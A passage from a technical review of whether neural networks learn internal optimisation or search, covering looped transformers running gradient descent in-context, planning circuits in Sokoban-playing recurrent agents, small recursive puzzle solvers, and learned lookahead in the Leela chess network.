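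A tied layer has to use the same step size in both steps. A step size of 0.4 minimises the worst-case error across the two directions, multiplying the error by 0.6 in one and by $-0.6$ in the other. After two steps, 36% of the error remains in each direction, and the loop needs ten steps to get below 1%. A looped network with a step counter could switch between two step sizes, but a plain linear loop has no counter.

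The comparison changes if the curvature is no longer 1 or 4:

| Curvature | Error left by step sizes 1 and 1/4 | Error left by 0.4 used twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 64% |
| 1 | 0% | 36% |
| 1.1 | 7% | 31% |
| 2.5 | 56% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 36% |
| 4.2 | 16% | 46% |
| 6 | 250% | 196% |

The untied network still does better when the curvature changes only slightly from its training values. The tied network does better for curvatures between about 1.3 and 3.7, which lie between the two training values. Above 5, both networks make the error grow. The tied network can also run for any number of steps, since a step size of 0.4 shrinks the error each time at every curvature below 5.

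With more layers, the untied solution becomes much more fragile. Suppose the training curvatures are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and five untied layers learn the matching step sizes, so no error remains. If the steepest curvature then changes from 16 to 16.5, the network multiplies the error in that direction by nearly 12. Five tied steps with the best single size reduce the error slowly, but the change does them little harm. They leave 53% of the error on the training curvatures and 74% after the change.

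This fragility comes from training on a few fixed curvatures, and a wider range would remove much of it. If training included every curvature from 1 to 4, two untied layers could use step sizes of about 0.69 and 0.28, which leave at most 22% of the error across that range. Using one step size twice still leaves up to 36%. Which network is less fragile therefore depends on the variety of training problems as well as on tying.

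### What the proofs establish

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a looped linear transformer would produce a multi-step optimiser. They recount that *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) had already proved that the best single layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix $A$ rescales the gradient so that different directions get different step sizes.

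For $L$ loops, the error depends on $A$ through a power. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of a prompt's inputs (how much they vary in each direction, and together), the loss is the average over prompts of

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(I-A^{1/2}\Sigma A^{1/2})^{2L}\right].$$

In one dimension, the squared error after $L$ steps of size $A$ at curvature $\Sigma$ is $(1-A\Sigma)^{2L}$, which is zero when $A=1/\Sigma$. Since $\Sigma$ differs a little from prompt to prompt, no fixed $A$ makes the error zero for every prompt. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best weights for a looped transformer make it run exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with $A$ close to the inverse of the average covariance. They also prove that training gets close to these weights if the inputs vary equally in all directions, the training steps are infinitely small, and one part of the weights starts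 at zero.

*Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, concludes that the learned block "necessarily" performs these iterations. That is too strong for trained transformers in general. The theorem covers linear attention, inputs from a bell-curve distribution, and weight matrices in which most entries are fixed at zero. It also requires a great many examples per prompt. Its condition is

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\le\frac{1}{2^{2L}},$$

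where $d$ is the number of inputs. For two loops and ten inputs, that means about 655 million examples.

In experiments, far fewer examples were enough. With five inputs, the trained matrix came very close to the predicted one even when a prompt had fewer than five examples. With ten inputs, one layer looped $L$ times reached about the same loss as $L$ untied layers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance.

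Later proofs come closer to matching experiments. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a looped linear transformer doesn't need an exponentially growing number of examples if the prompt's examples are well conditioned, meaning that the largest curvature is only a moderate multiple $\kappa$ of the smallest. Its bound on the error shrinks as $\exp(-T/2\kappa)$ over $T$ loops. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) argues that Gatmiry and colleagues' bound on the loss is worse than what a single step achieves, so it could not show that looping helps. The 2025 paper proves a tighter bound, under which two or more loops outperform one layer.

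*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024), a second paper by Gatmiry and colleagues, compares looped networks with untied ones, which the results above do not cover. In its setting, the curvatures of different prompts range from 1 to $\kappa$. If each layer may update only the labels, the depth needed grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so quadrupling $\kappa$ doubles the number of layers. Untied layers can achieve this by following the Chebyshev method, which uses a planned series of different step sizes, like the 0.69 and 0.28 above. If layers may also change the inputs, the depth needed grows only with $\log\kappa$, and a looped network can match that.

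Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that the fragility in the five-layer example can be extreme. For some training distributions, an untied network with $L$ layers can have zero training loss but make large errors on a test distribution that differs by an amount on the order of $9^{-L}$. The best looped network generalises to most other distributions on the same range, provided that training included enough prompts with high curvature. Their experiments on simple regression agree with these results. The theorem establishes that some untied solutions with the lowest training loss are fragile, but not how often training on more varied data would find them.

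### A second-order method without a loop

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that ordinary untied transformers learn something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. Newton's method is a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope.

For a single curvature $s$, the solution requires dividing by $s$. Newton's method keeps an estimate $m$ of $1/s$ and improves it using only multiplication and subtraction:

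$$m\leftarrow m(2-sm).$$

Each step squares the relative error $1-sm$. Starting from 0.6, the error falls to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003 in four steps. Gradient descent that multiplies the error by 0.6 each time would only reduce it to 0.08 in the same number of steps.

Fu and colleagues report that each middle layer of a trained transformer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. They also construct a transformer that runs $k$ iterations in $k$ layers plus a fixed number of extra layers. The trained transformer makes more progress per layer than this construction, so training probably did not reproduce it exactly. Similar progress from layer to layer is also weaker evidence that the transformer runs Newton's method than matching weights would be.

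Their result makes it harder to link weight tying with optimisation. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the Newton construction uses the same weights in every layer, so it is a looped transformer. Networks trained without tying therefore seem to have matched the speed of a method that a single repeated block can run. The finding may also be compatible with GD++, which changes the inputs in a way that speeds up later steps. Both methods are optimisers, so the dispute is over which one the untied networks learned.

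### Optimisers that arise from predicting sequences

One might object that these networks learned to fit data because their training consisted of fitting data. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained untied transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence followed its own rule, with $s_{t+1}=Ws_t$ plus noise in the simplest case and a new random matrix $W$ every time. A good prediction requires an estimate $\Phi$ of that matrix, and a natural objective for it is the error on the sequence so far:

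$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2.$$

The first layer learned to copy the previous item into each position, which turns the sequence into pairs of inputs and targets. When given these pairs directly, a single linear attention layer learned to perform one gradient step on $L_t$ almost exactly.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. In a six-layer linear network, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy, so the learned solution was very regular. But von Oswald and colleagues could not connect the resulting formula exactly to their theoretical optimiser, so they turned to probes. With each layer, the probes could more accurately recover both the next item and a version of the current input corrected for curvature. The researchers concluded that the network lowers the prediction error and evens out the curvatures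 at the same time.

Standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention gave similar results. As sequences got longer, their error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical optimiser, whose settings the researchers had chosen to make it accurate, not to match the transformers. When inputs had many dimensions, the researchers could replace softmax attention with linear attention in any one layer after the first with very little loss in performance.

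Von Oswald and colleagues trained the networks on sequences, then gave them ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$, and so on. The copying layer pairs every item with the next, so it also creates false pairs such as $(y_1,x_2)$. The networks' error rose and then fell as more examples arrived. Exact least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs produced a similar curve. Many methods could give similar correct answers, but few would produce this error curve, so the match is good evidence that the networks fit a linear model to the pairs. It doesn't show how many steps they take to do so.

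### Whether language models learn this way

Linear attention is a large simplification. In tests by von Oswald and colleagues, one head of softmax attention could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because training gave them opposite errors that nearly cancelled. When the researchers added a feed-forward layer before the attention, the network learned to fit sine waves by running a gradient step on that layer's features. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn classification tasks by kernel gradient descent, which uses a measure of similarity between examples. These studies use more realistic architectures, but their tasks are still small and artificial.

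Whether large pretrained models learn from their prompts by gradient descent remains disputed. Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that GPT models implicitly do so, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examines the question. One reason for doubt is that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, whereas a gradient step sums the contributions of all the examples, so their order should not matter. This does not rule out a learned optimiser, because in most language models each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the processing of the first examples cannot take account of later ones. Von Oswald and colleagues note that simply stacking gradient steps under this restriction gives a biased and slower algorithm.

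Induction heads could also explain much of what language models do with examples. An induction head finds earlier items that resemble the current one and predicts whatever followed them. This mechanism also begins by copying the previous item into each position, so finding that copying layer in a language model would not show whether the model was using retrieval or optimisation. On the synthetic sequences, von Oswald and colleagues could separate the two because similarity-based prediction gets worse as the inputs gain dimensions, while least squares hardly does. Ordinary text has no known $W$ for making the same comparison. In their 2022 paper, they expected gradient descent to be one of several possible mechanisms and to explain only part of in-context learning.

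## Search learned by recurrent agents and puzzle solvers

A loop that fits a regression line can keep one candidate and improve it, but a puzzle with several possible routes may require keeping more than one candidate and dropping those that fail. This is closer to what people usually mean by search, and the best evidence that a trained network does it comes from Sokoban.

In this game, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target can also block the only way to another target. A wrong push, unlike a walk down the wrong corridor, can make the level unsolvable, so it helps to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

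### An agent that runs its layers three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its moves earn more reward, without giving it a simulator of the game. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and received a small penalty for every step.

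The design is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. To update a square, the layer applies small filters to that square and its neighbours, and learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers with separate weights and runs all three in order three times before each move. Each pass through the three layers is called a "tick". The agent therefore applies nine layers per move using three sets of weights. At every tick, each layer receives the encoded picture of the level again, which is called input injection. The last layer's output also goes back to the first.

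The state also carries over from one move to the next, so the agent is recurrent over both depth and time. Sokoban has no hidden information and no chance events, so each new image shows only the result of the agent's own move. If the plan improves between moves, continued computation is the likely reason.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for an untied residual network (ResNet) and 84% for an agent with an explicit model of the game. The gap between the DRC and the ResNet was much larger after 20 million steps, when the DRC solved 80% and the ResNet 14%.

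Guez and colleagues list about 2 million weights for the DRC and 53 million for the ResNet. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, rebuilt the two networks with 1.29 million and 3.07 million weights. They report that the original authors confirmed typographical errors in some of the published counts. The rebuilt networks solved these percentages of levels:

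| Training steps | DRC, ordinary levels | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC, medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 18.6 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 | 59.4 |

The layer sizes imply that the DRC and the ResNet each perform roughly 140 million multiplications per move, so extra computation before each move does not explain the DRC's better performance. However, the DRC continues from its earlier state and has applied 90 layers in sequence after ten moves, whereas the ResNet starts afresh at every move. Hubinger and colleagues expected statefulness to provide this advantage, but the comparison cannot separate it from the effect of sharing weights.

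The choice of levels also favours networks with memory. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC with its state erased at every step, then built the medium set from levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. This DRC still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so most of those do not require a plan carried between moves. Selecting the levels it failed probably makes other memoryless networks, including the ResNet, look worse.

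Guez and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of weight sharing by comparing three DRCs that all apply nine layers per move. Repeating a single layer nine times worked less well than DRC(3,3), perhaps because one layer has too few weights. Nine separate layers learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score, and after a billion steps they solved more of the medium levels (94% against 91.5%). Repeating layers within a move therefore sped up early learning but was not necessary for good play. None of the three designs is fully untied, because even the version with nine separate layers reuses them at the next move, starting from the state they left behind.

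### Decoding a plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour: success on new levels, learning from little data, and improvement with more time. We can't tell from these results what happens inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the activations of a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves.

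For every square, they tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Their linear probes used only the 32 activations at that square, so each had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the original picture, and adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped little. The agent evidently stores each part of its plan at the matching place on the grid.

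The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually links boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched this map change on individual levels. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, which resembles a parallel bidirectional search. On one level, the map first showed a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. On another, the agent changed which box it planned to push to which target. In these selected examples, the agent revised its plan before acting on it.

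Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the map. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The random patterns in the table are a control of similar size:

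| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the decoded map also switched to the long route, so the intervention changed the plan as well as the next move.

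In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, using standard difficult levels instead of hand-built ones. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they only required that at least one of the three alternative directions work without causing an obvious dead end. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the looser measure. The agent therefore acts mainly on its plan for the boxes. The probe could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

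### What the agent does with extra time

To test whether more computation would help, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents received the same picture at each step but could keep updating their state. DRCs then solved about 5% more medium levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose state was not arranged as a grid, did not improve, so recurrence alone is not enough for a network to benefit from extra steps.

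Bush and colleagues gave their agent five such steps, or 15 extra ticks, and found that the plan decoded by their probes matched its later behaviour more closely as the ticks went on. They also examined the agent after every million steps of early training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plan well.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of computation raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, and that more than 16 slightly reduced the benefit. On levels the agent solved only with extra computation, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have it. The extra computation seems to have helped by preventing greedy pushes.

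Even when it was not made to stand still, the trained agent sometimes walked in a circle and returned to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent was giving itself more time to plan.

Several results support this. On hard levels, the researchers compared the decoded plan with the agent's later pushes using F1, a score that penalises both missed pushes and false alarms. Plans scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matched times in other episodes. They improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle by making the agent stand still for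 the same number of steps, it followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps on at least 60% of levels.

This is good evidence that the agent walks in circles to compute, but it does not show that the agent is searching, since a parity counter also needs time. The researchers found no link between a level's need for thinking time and the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine to solve it. They also could not find several plans represented at once, or a value for each plan. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

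### How routes grow, fail and compete

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's weights and found much of what the probes had missed, as they report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The three layers of DRC(3,3) have 96 channels in total, each a grid of activations. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a strong activation at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction.

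Erasing what these channels stored and letting the network recompute it from a single picture reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

Some path channels store moves that the agent will make much later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is finished, then passes it to a short-term channel. The agent can therefore keep later moves in its plan separate from the next push.

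Because the plan is visible in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the filters build it. Some filters detect boxes and targets and start short path segments beside them. Others extend a segment to the next square in the same direction, and weaker filters turn it around a corner. Segments grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. If each end grew by one square per tick, the two ends of a 12-square route would meet after six ticks, which is two moves.

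Walls and other obstacles add negative activation to the path channels. The extension filters spread negative values as well as positive ones, so when a segment hits a wall, they erase it from the blocked end backward. On one level, a path growing backward from a target reached a junction where it could go up or turn left. It went up, because the straight filters are stronger, then turned right at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation spread back along the path and weakened the upward route, so the left branch could replace it. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the agent did not backtrack, and its final plan ran through that wall.

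Routes compete through connections that let each direction suppress the others at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes were about equally active, but the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of filters and the same competition in four other networks trained from different random starts.

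The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure. In the 2024 study, the agent's recurrent core could solve long zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16, no matter how many extra steps it ran. Strengthening the extension filters by a factor of 1.2 let it solve similar levels up to 25×25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve one 40×40 level. The original network had enough time for the longer paths but could not keep them stable.

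### What the routes compete for

These experiments show that the network performs incremental search, which a chain of correct intermediate results could not show. The network holds alternative routes at the same time and drops some of them, and it stops doing so when researchers disable the connections responsible.

The search's objective is less obvious. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Targets add support for a route, obstacles reduce it, and the network selects the better-supported direction. Each activation therefore represents a piece of the plan and also scores that piece, which helps explain why the earlier attempt to find a separate value for each plan failed.

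The score does not match the training reward, because the agent loses reward with every step but its activations do not measure a route's length. The agent usually prefers a shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. If one route has 6 squares and another has 10, the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses the other. The researchers used this difference in timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A network can therefore tend to choose shorter routes without calculating their lengths, so that preference is weaker evidence of an explicit length comparison than it might seem.

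In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser and, unlike transformers that fit a regression inside a prompt, an agentic one. The case is strong if a standard that the network uses to choose between routes counts as an objective. Here the standard is roughly that a route should connect a box to a target without running into obstacles, which anyone can state without running the network. It is harder to say whether the agent represents that standard explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require, because the same activations encode both the route and its score.

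The interventions described so far also changed routes and moves but did not change the goal. A more direct test would be to move a target in the channels that mark targets and check whether the same filters build a route to the new location. The experimenter would also have to alter the encoded picture, because it enters every layer at every tick and would otherwise restore the original target.

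### Plans in a network without recurrence

The ResNet has no recurrence, so it can test whether these results depend on it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict box directions from all of the ResNet's layers. The probe scored 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), although the ResNet was tested on medium levels and the DRC on hard ones. The ResNet probe still predicted about 80% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of a ResNet planning in Sokoban.

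Probes on single ResNet layers improved over the first four layers and reached at most 63.9%, so different layers probably work out different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve from one move to the next, because the ResNet recomputes it each time. An untied network can therefore form a long plan in a single pass, but these probe results do not show how. It might extend and prune routes as the DRC does, or recognise common layouts and the pushes that suit them.

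At the other extreme, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a one-layer DRC that ran only once per move. It too had a readable plan that improved with thinking time, and it walked in circles at the start of levels. Repeated ticks within a move are therefore unnecessary as long as the network can continue its computation at the next move.

In the mechanism the 2025 study found, weight sharing lets the DRC reuse its route-extending filters at every tick, whereas a stack of separate layers would need suitable filters at each depth. Because both networks are convolutional, neither has to learn a separate rule for each part of the board. Tracing the ResNet's filters in the same detail would show whether it also learned route competition.

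### Small networks that revise an answer

Other recurrent networks work on a complete answer to a puzzle instead of choosing one move at a time. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) learns sudoku, mazes and ARC tasks from about 1,000 examples with only 27 million weights. In an ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

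HRM has two recurrent modules with separate weights. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes its computation as a number of high-level cycles, each containing several low-level steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which uses one two-layer network for both jobs and has at most 7 million weights. Its updates have the form

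$$z\leftarrow f(z,\;y+e),\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,\;z).$$

Here $e$ is the encoded puzzle, $z$ is a working state and $y$ is the state that holds the answer so far. The network $f$ updates $z$ several times and then uses the result to update $y$. An outer loop repeats this procedure from where it left off, and training scores the answer after each round, which is called deep supervision.

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports scores of 44.6% for TRM and 40.3% for HRM on ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC benchmark. TRM, which shares one network between the two jobs, scored higher with about a quarter of the weights. The models also differ in other details of training, so sharing may not explain the whole gain.

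TRM's answer state $y$ may be useful simply because it gives later steps access to earlier ones. This would not require TRM to judge a candidate answer and improve it, although the presence of $y$ makes TRM appear to do so. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a related design, based on this conjecture, that replaces $y$ with a shortcut from an earlier state. The paper also reports that accuracy fell from 87.4% to 77.6% in a version of TRM with more latent features, meant to operate at several scales.

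Deep supervision also makes improvement over rounds hard to interpret. It trains every round to produce a better answer than a loop scored only at the end might give at that point. Iterative refinement should therefore produce steady improvement whether or not the network represents the rules as an objective.

### What drives the puzzle scores

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model's creators had claimed 41% on ARC-AGI-1, but on hidden tasks it scored 32% on that benchmark and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. Replacing the two-module design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference to performance. The outer loop, which had received much less attention, contributed substantially, especially during training.

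*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) emphasised the difference between the model's two modules. After training, activity varied in more independent directions in the high-level module than in the low-level one, while in an untrained model the two were nearly equal. Training therefore made the modules specialise, but ARC Prize's result suggests that this specialisation mattered little to the score.

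The outer loop reuses the same weights, adds more steps, and gives training an extra score after each round. Removing the loop removes all three, so the large effect of removing it can't be attributed to weight tying alone. To isolate the effect of weight sharing, one would replace the rounds with copies of the network that don't share weights, train them at the same effective depth, and still score the answer after every copy.

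Another part of the performance comes from data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by transforming existing ones, for instance by rotating a grid or changing its colours. ARC Prize found this critical in training, although 300 versions of a task were enough, compared with the 1,000 used by the original model. It also found that transfer between tasks contributed little and that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the evaluation tasks.

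TRM also depends on specific tasks. The network receives each ARC task's identifying label along with the grid. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. If the network worked out the rule afresh from the grid, it should have solved at least some tasks without the correct label. The same analysis found that a majority vote over 1,000 transformed samples added 10.75 percentage points over a single run. This vote happens outside the network and selects the most common answer without checking whether it follows the rule.

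Sudoku makes the loop easier to study because every puzzle has the same rules. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM could fail a sudoku with only one empty cell, which a person can fill by finding the digit missing from its row. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to the lack of a reliable fixed point, meaning that the loop can move away from a correct answer after reaching it.

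On harder puzzles, the answer stayed wrong until one critical step suddenly made it right. Ren and Liu also found several fixed points, so the loop could get stuck on a wrong answer. They describe HRM as guessing rather than reasoning, and suggest producing more guesses by perturbing the input or combining models from different stages or runs of training.

The sudden step is compatible with search, since a program that tries one possibility after another also succeeds suddenly when it reaches the right one. The one-cell failures are stronger evidence against search, because a search that checked its answers against the rules of sudoku would easily solve such a puzzle, and the check would give it a basis for keeping the solution. HRM may still compare possibilities on some puzzles, but in these results it looks more like a loop that settles into one of several learned states than one that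 reliably tests candidates.

Some newer designs try to make the loop settle on correct answers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites one, Equilibrium Reasoners, which trains a loop so that its fixed points are solutions. This could stop the loop from losing correct answers without making it compare alternatives.

Stronger evidence would require interventions like those in Sokoban, because, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a readout alone does not reveal the mechanism. A researcher could give HRM or TRM a sudoku in which a cell might hold a 3 or a 7, and look for both possibilities in the working state. If the 7 led to a conflict several steps later, a network that searches should weaken the 7 and return to the 3. Blocking the signal from that conflict should then leave the 7 in place, much as removing the signal from a wall left a Sokoban agent with a route it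 could not follow.

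## Search learned by networks without shared layers

Neither Sokoban network shows whether search depends on reusing weights. The agent reuses its filters at every tick, and probes of the untied network did not reveal how it formed its plan. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, provides a better test. It combines a tree search with a neural network whose 15 transformer layers all have separate weights. Researchers who removed the tree search found signs that the network looks several moves ahead in a single pass. If this lookahead amounts to search, a network can search without recurrence.

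### How a network picks a move in one pass

In normal play, Leela's network gives the tree search a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). The tree search uses these to decide which continuations to explore, then plays the move it has visited most. Training adjusts the policy to match the share of visits each move received in such searches. A researcher can switch off the tree search and play the move with the highest policy probability.

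The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, $u$ for a piece leaving it and $v$ for a piece landing on it. The score for moving from square $s$ to square $t$ is

$$\ell(s\to t)=u_s\cdot v_t.$$

The network scores all the moves at once, a program discards the illegal ones, and softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities. No program plays any of the moves out on a board. If only two moves are legal, with scores of 3 and 2, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes a design of this kind that added over 100 points to the full engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

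Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a bot using only a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above that of most amateurs.

### Strong play from another program's search

A high rating doesn't show that a network searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their network receives a position and one possible move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the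 highest prediction.

The largest network, with 16 layers and 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Against other bots it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that ratings against people and against bots are hard to compare, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Stockfish also helped their bot a little, by choosing among its top moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.

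Here, Stockfish looked ahead before training, and the program around the network compares the moves, so the network itself need not do either. The network solved 95.4% of the 10,000 test puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in training, so it isn't retrieving stored positions. But it could evaluate a new position by recognising familiar features. For example, a knight that attacks the king and queen at once usually wins the queen, and a network can learn to value that pattern without working out the next two moves.

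Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. They showed that its answers approximate Stockfish's, but they did not examine how the transformer computes them. It may search internally, or it may have learned to evaluate positions very well without searching.

The network's evaluations are good, but it sometimes fails to finish a won game because it can switch between winning plans from one turn to the next. The training data gave every forced checkmate Stockfish found a 100% chance of winning, so the network can rate a mate in three and a mate in five equally. It also has no memory of its previous move.

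Unfamiliar versions of chess also test for search, because a program that searches can do so from any position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained to copy moves. The network followed the rules in very unusual positions, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, in which one side has a crowd of pawns. This is consistent with the network relying on evaluations learned from ordinary chess, though a network that used those evaluations in a search would also play worse. Against people on Lichess, the network played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess.

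### Future moves inside Leela

Playing strength cannot show whether a network has learned to search, so Jenner and colleagues looked inside Leela's policy network. To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept the 22,500 in which Leela gave each correct move at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

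In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

They made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn, chosen so that Leela no longer chose the correct move while the smaller network's output barely changed. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to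 cut 50% to 37%.

The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in late layers. Information about the third move therefore seems to travel through the layers to the first move's landing square, which the policy head uses to score that move.

Each attention head has a 64 by 64 grid of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues found that in one head, L12H12, the first move's landing square often receives information from the third move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

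Other heads follow how pieces move. A knight head, for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads matching the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from reading the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela evidently uses information about the moves a piece could make from a square it has not yet reached.

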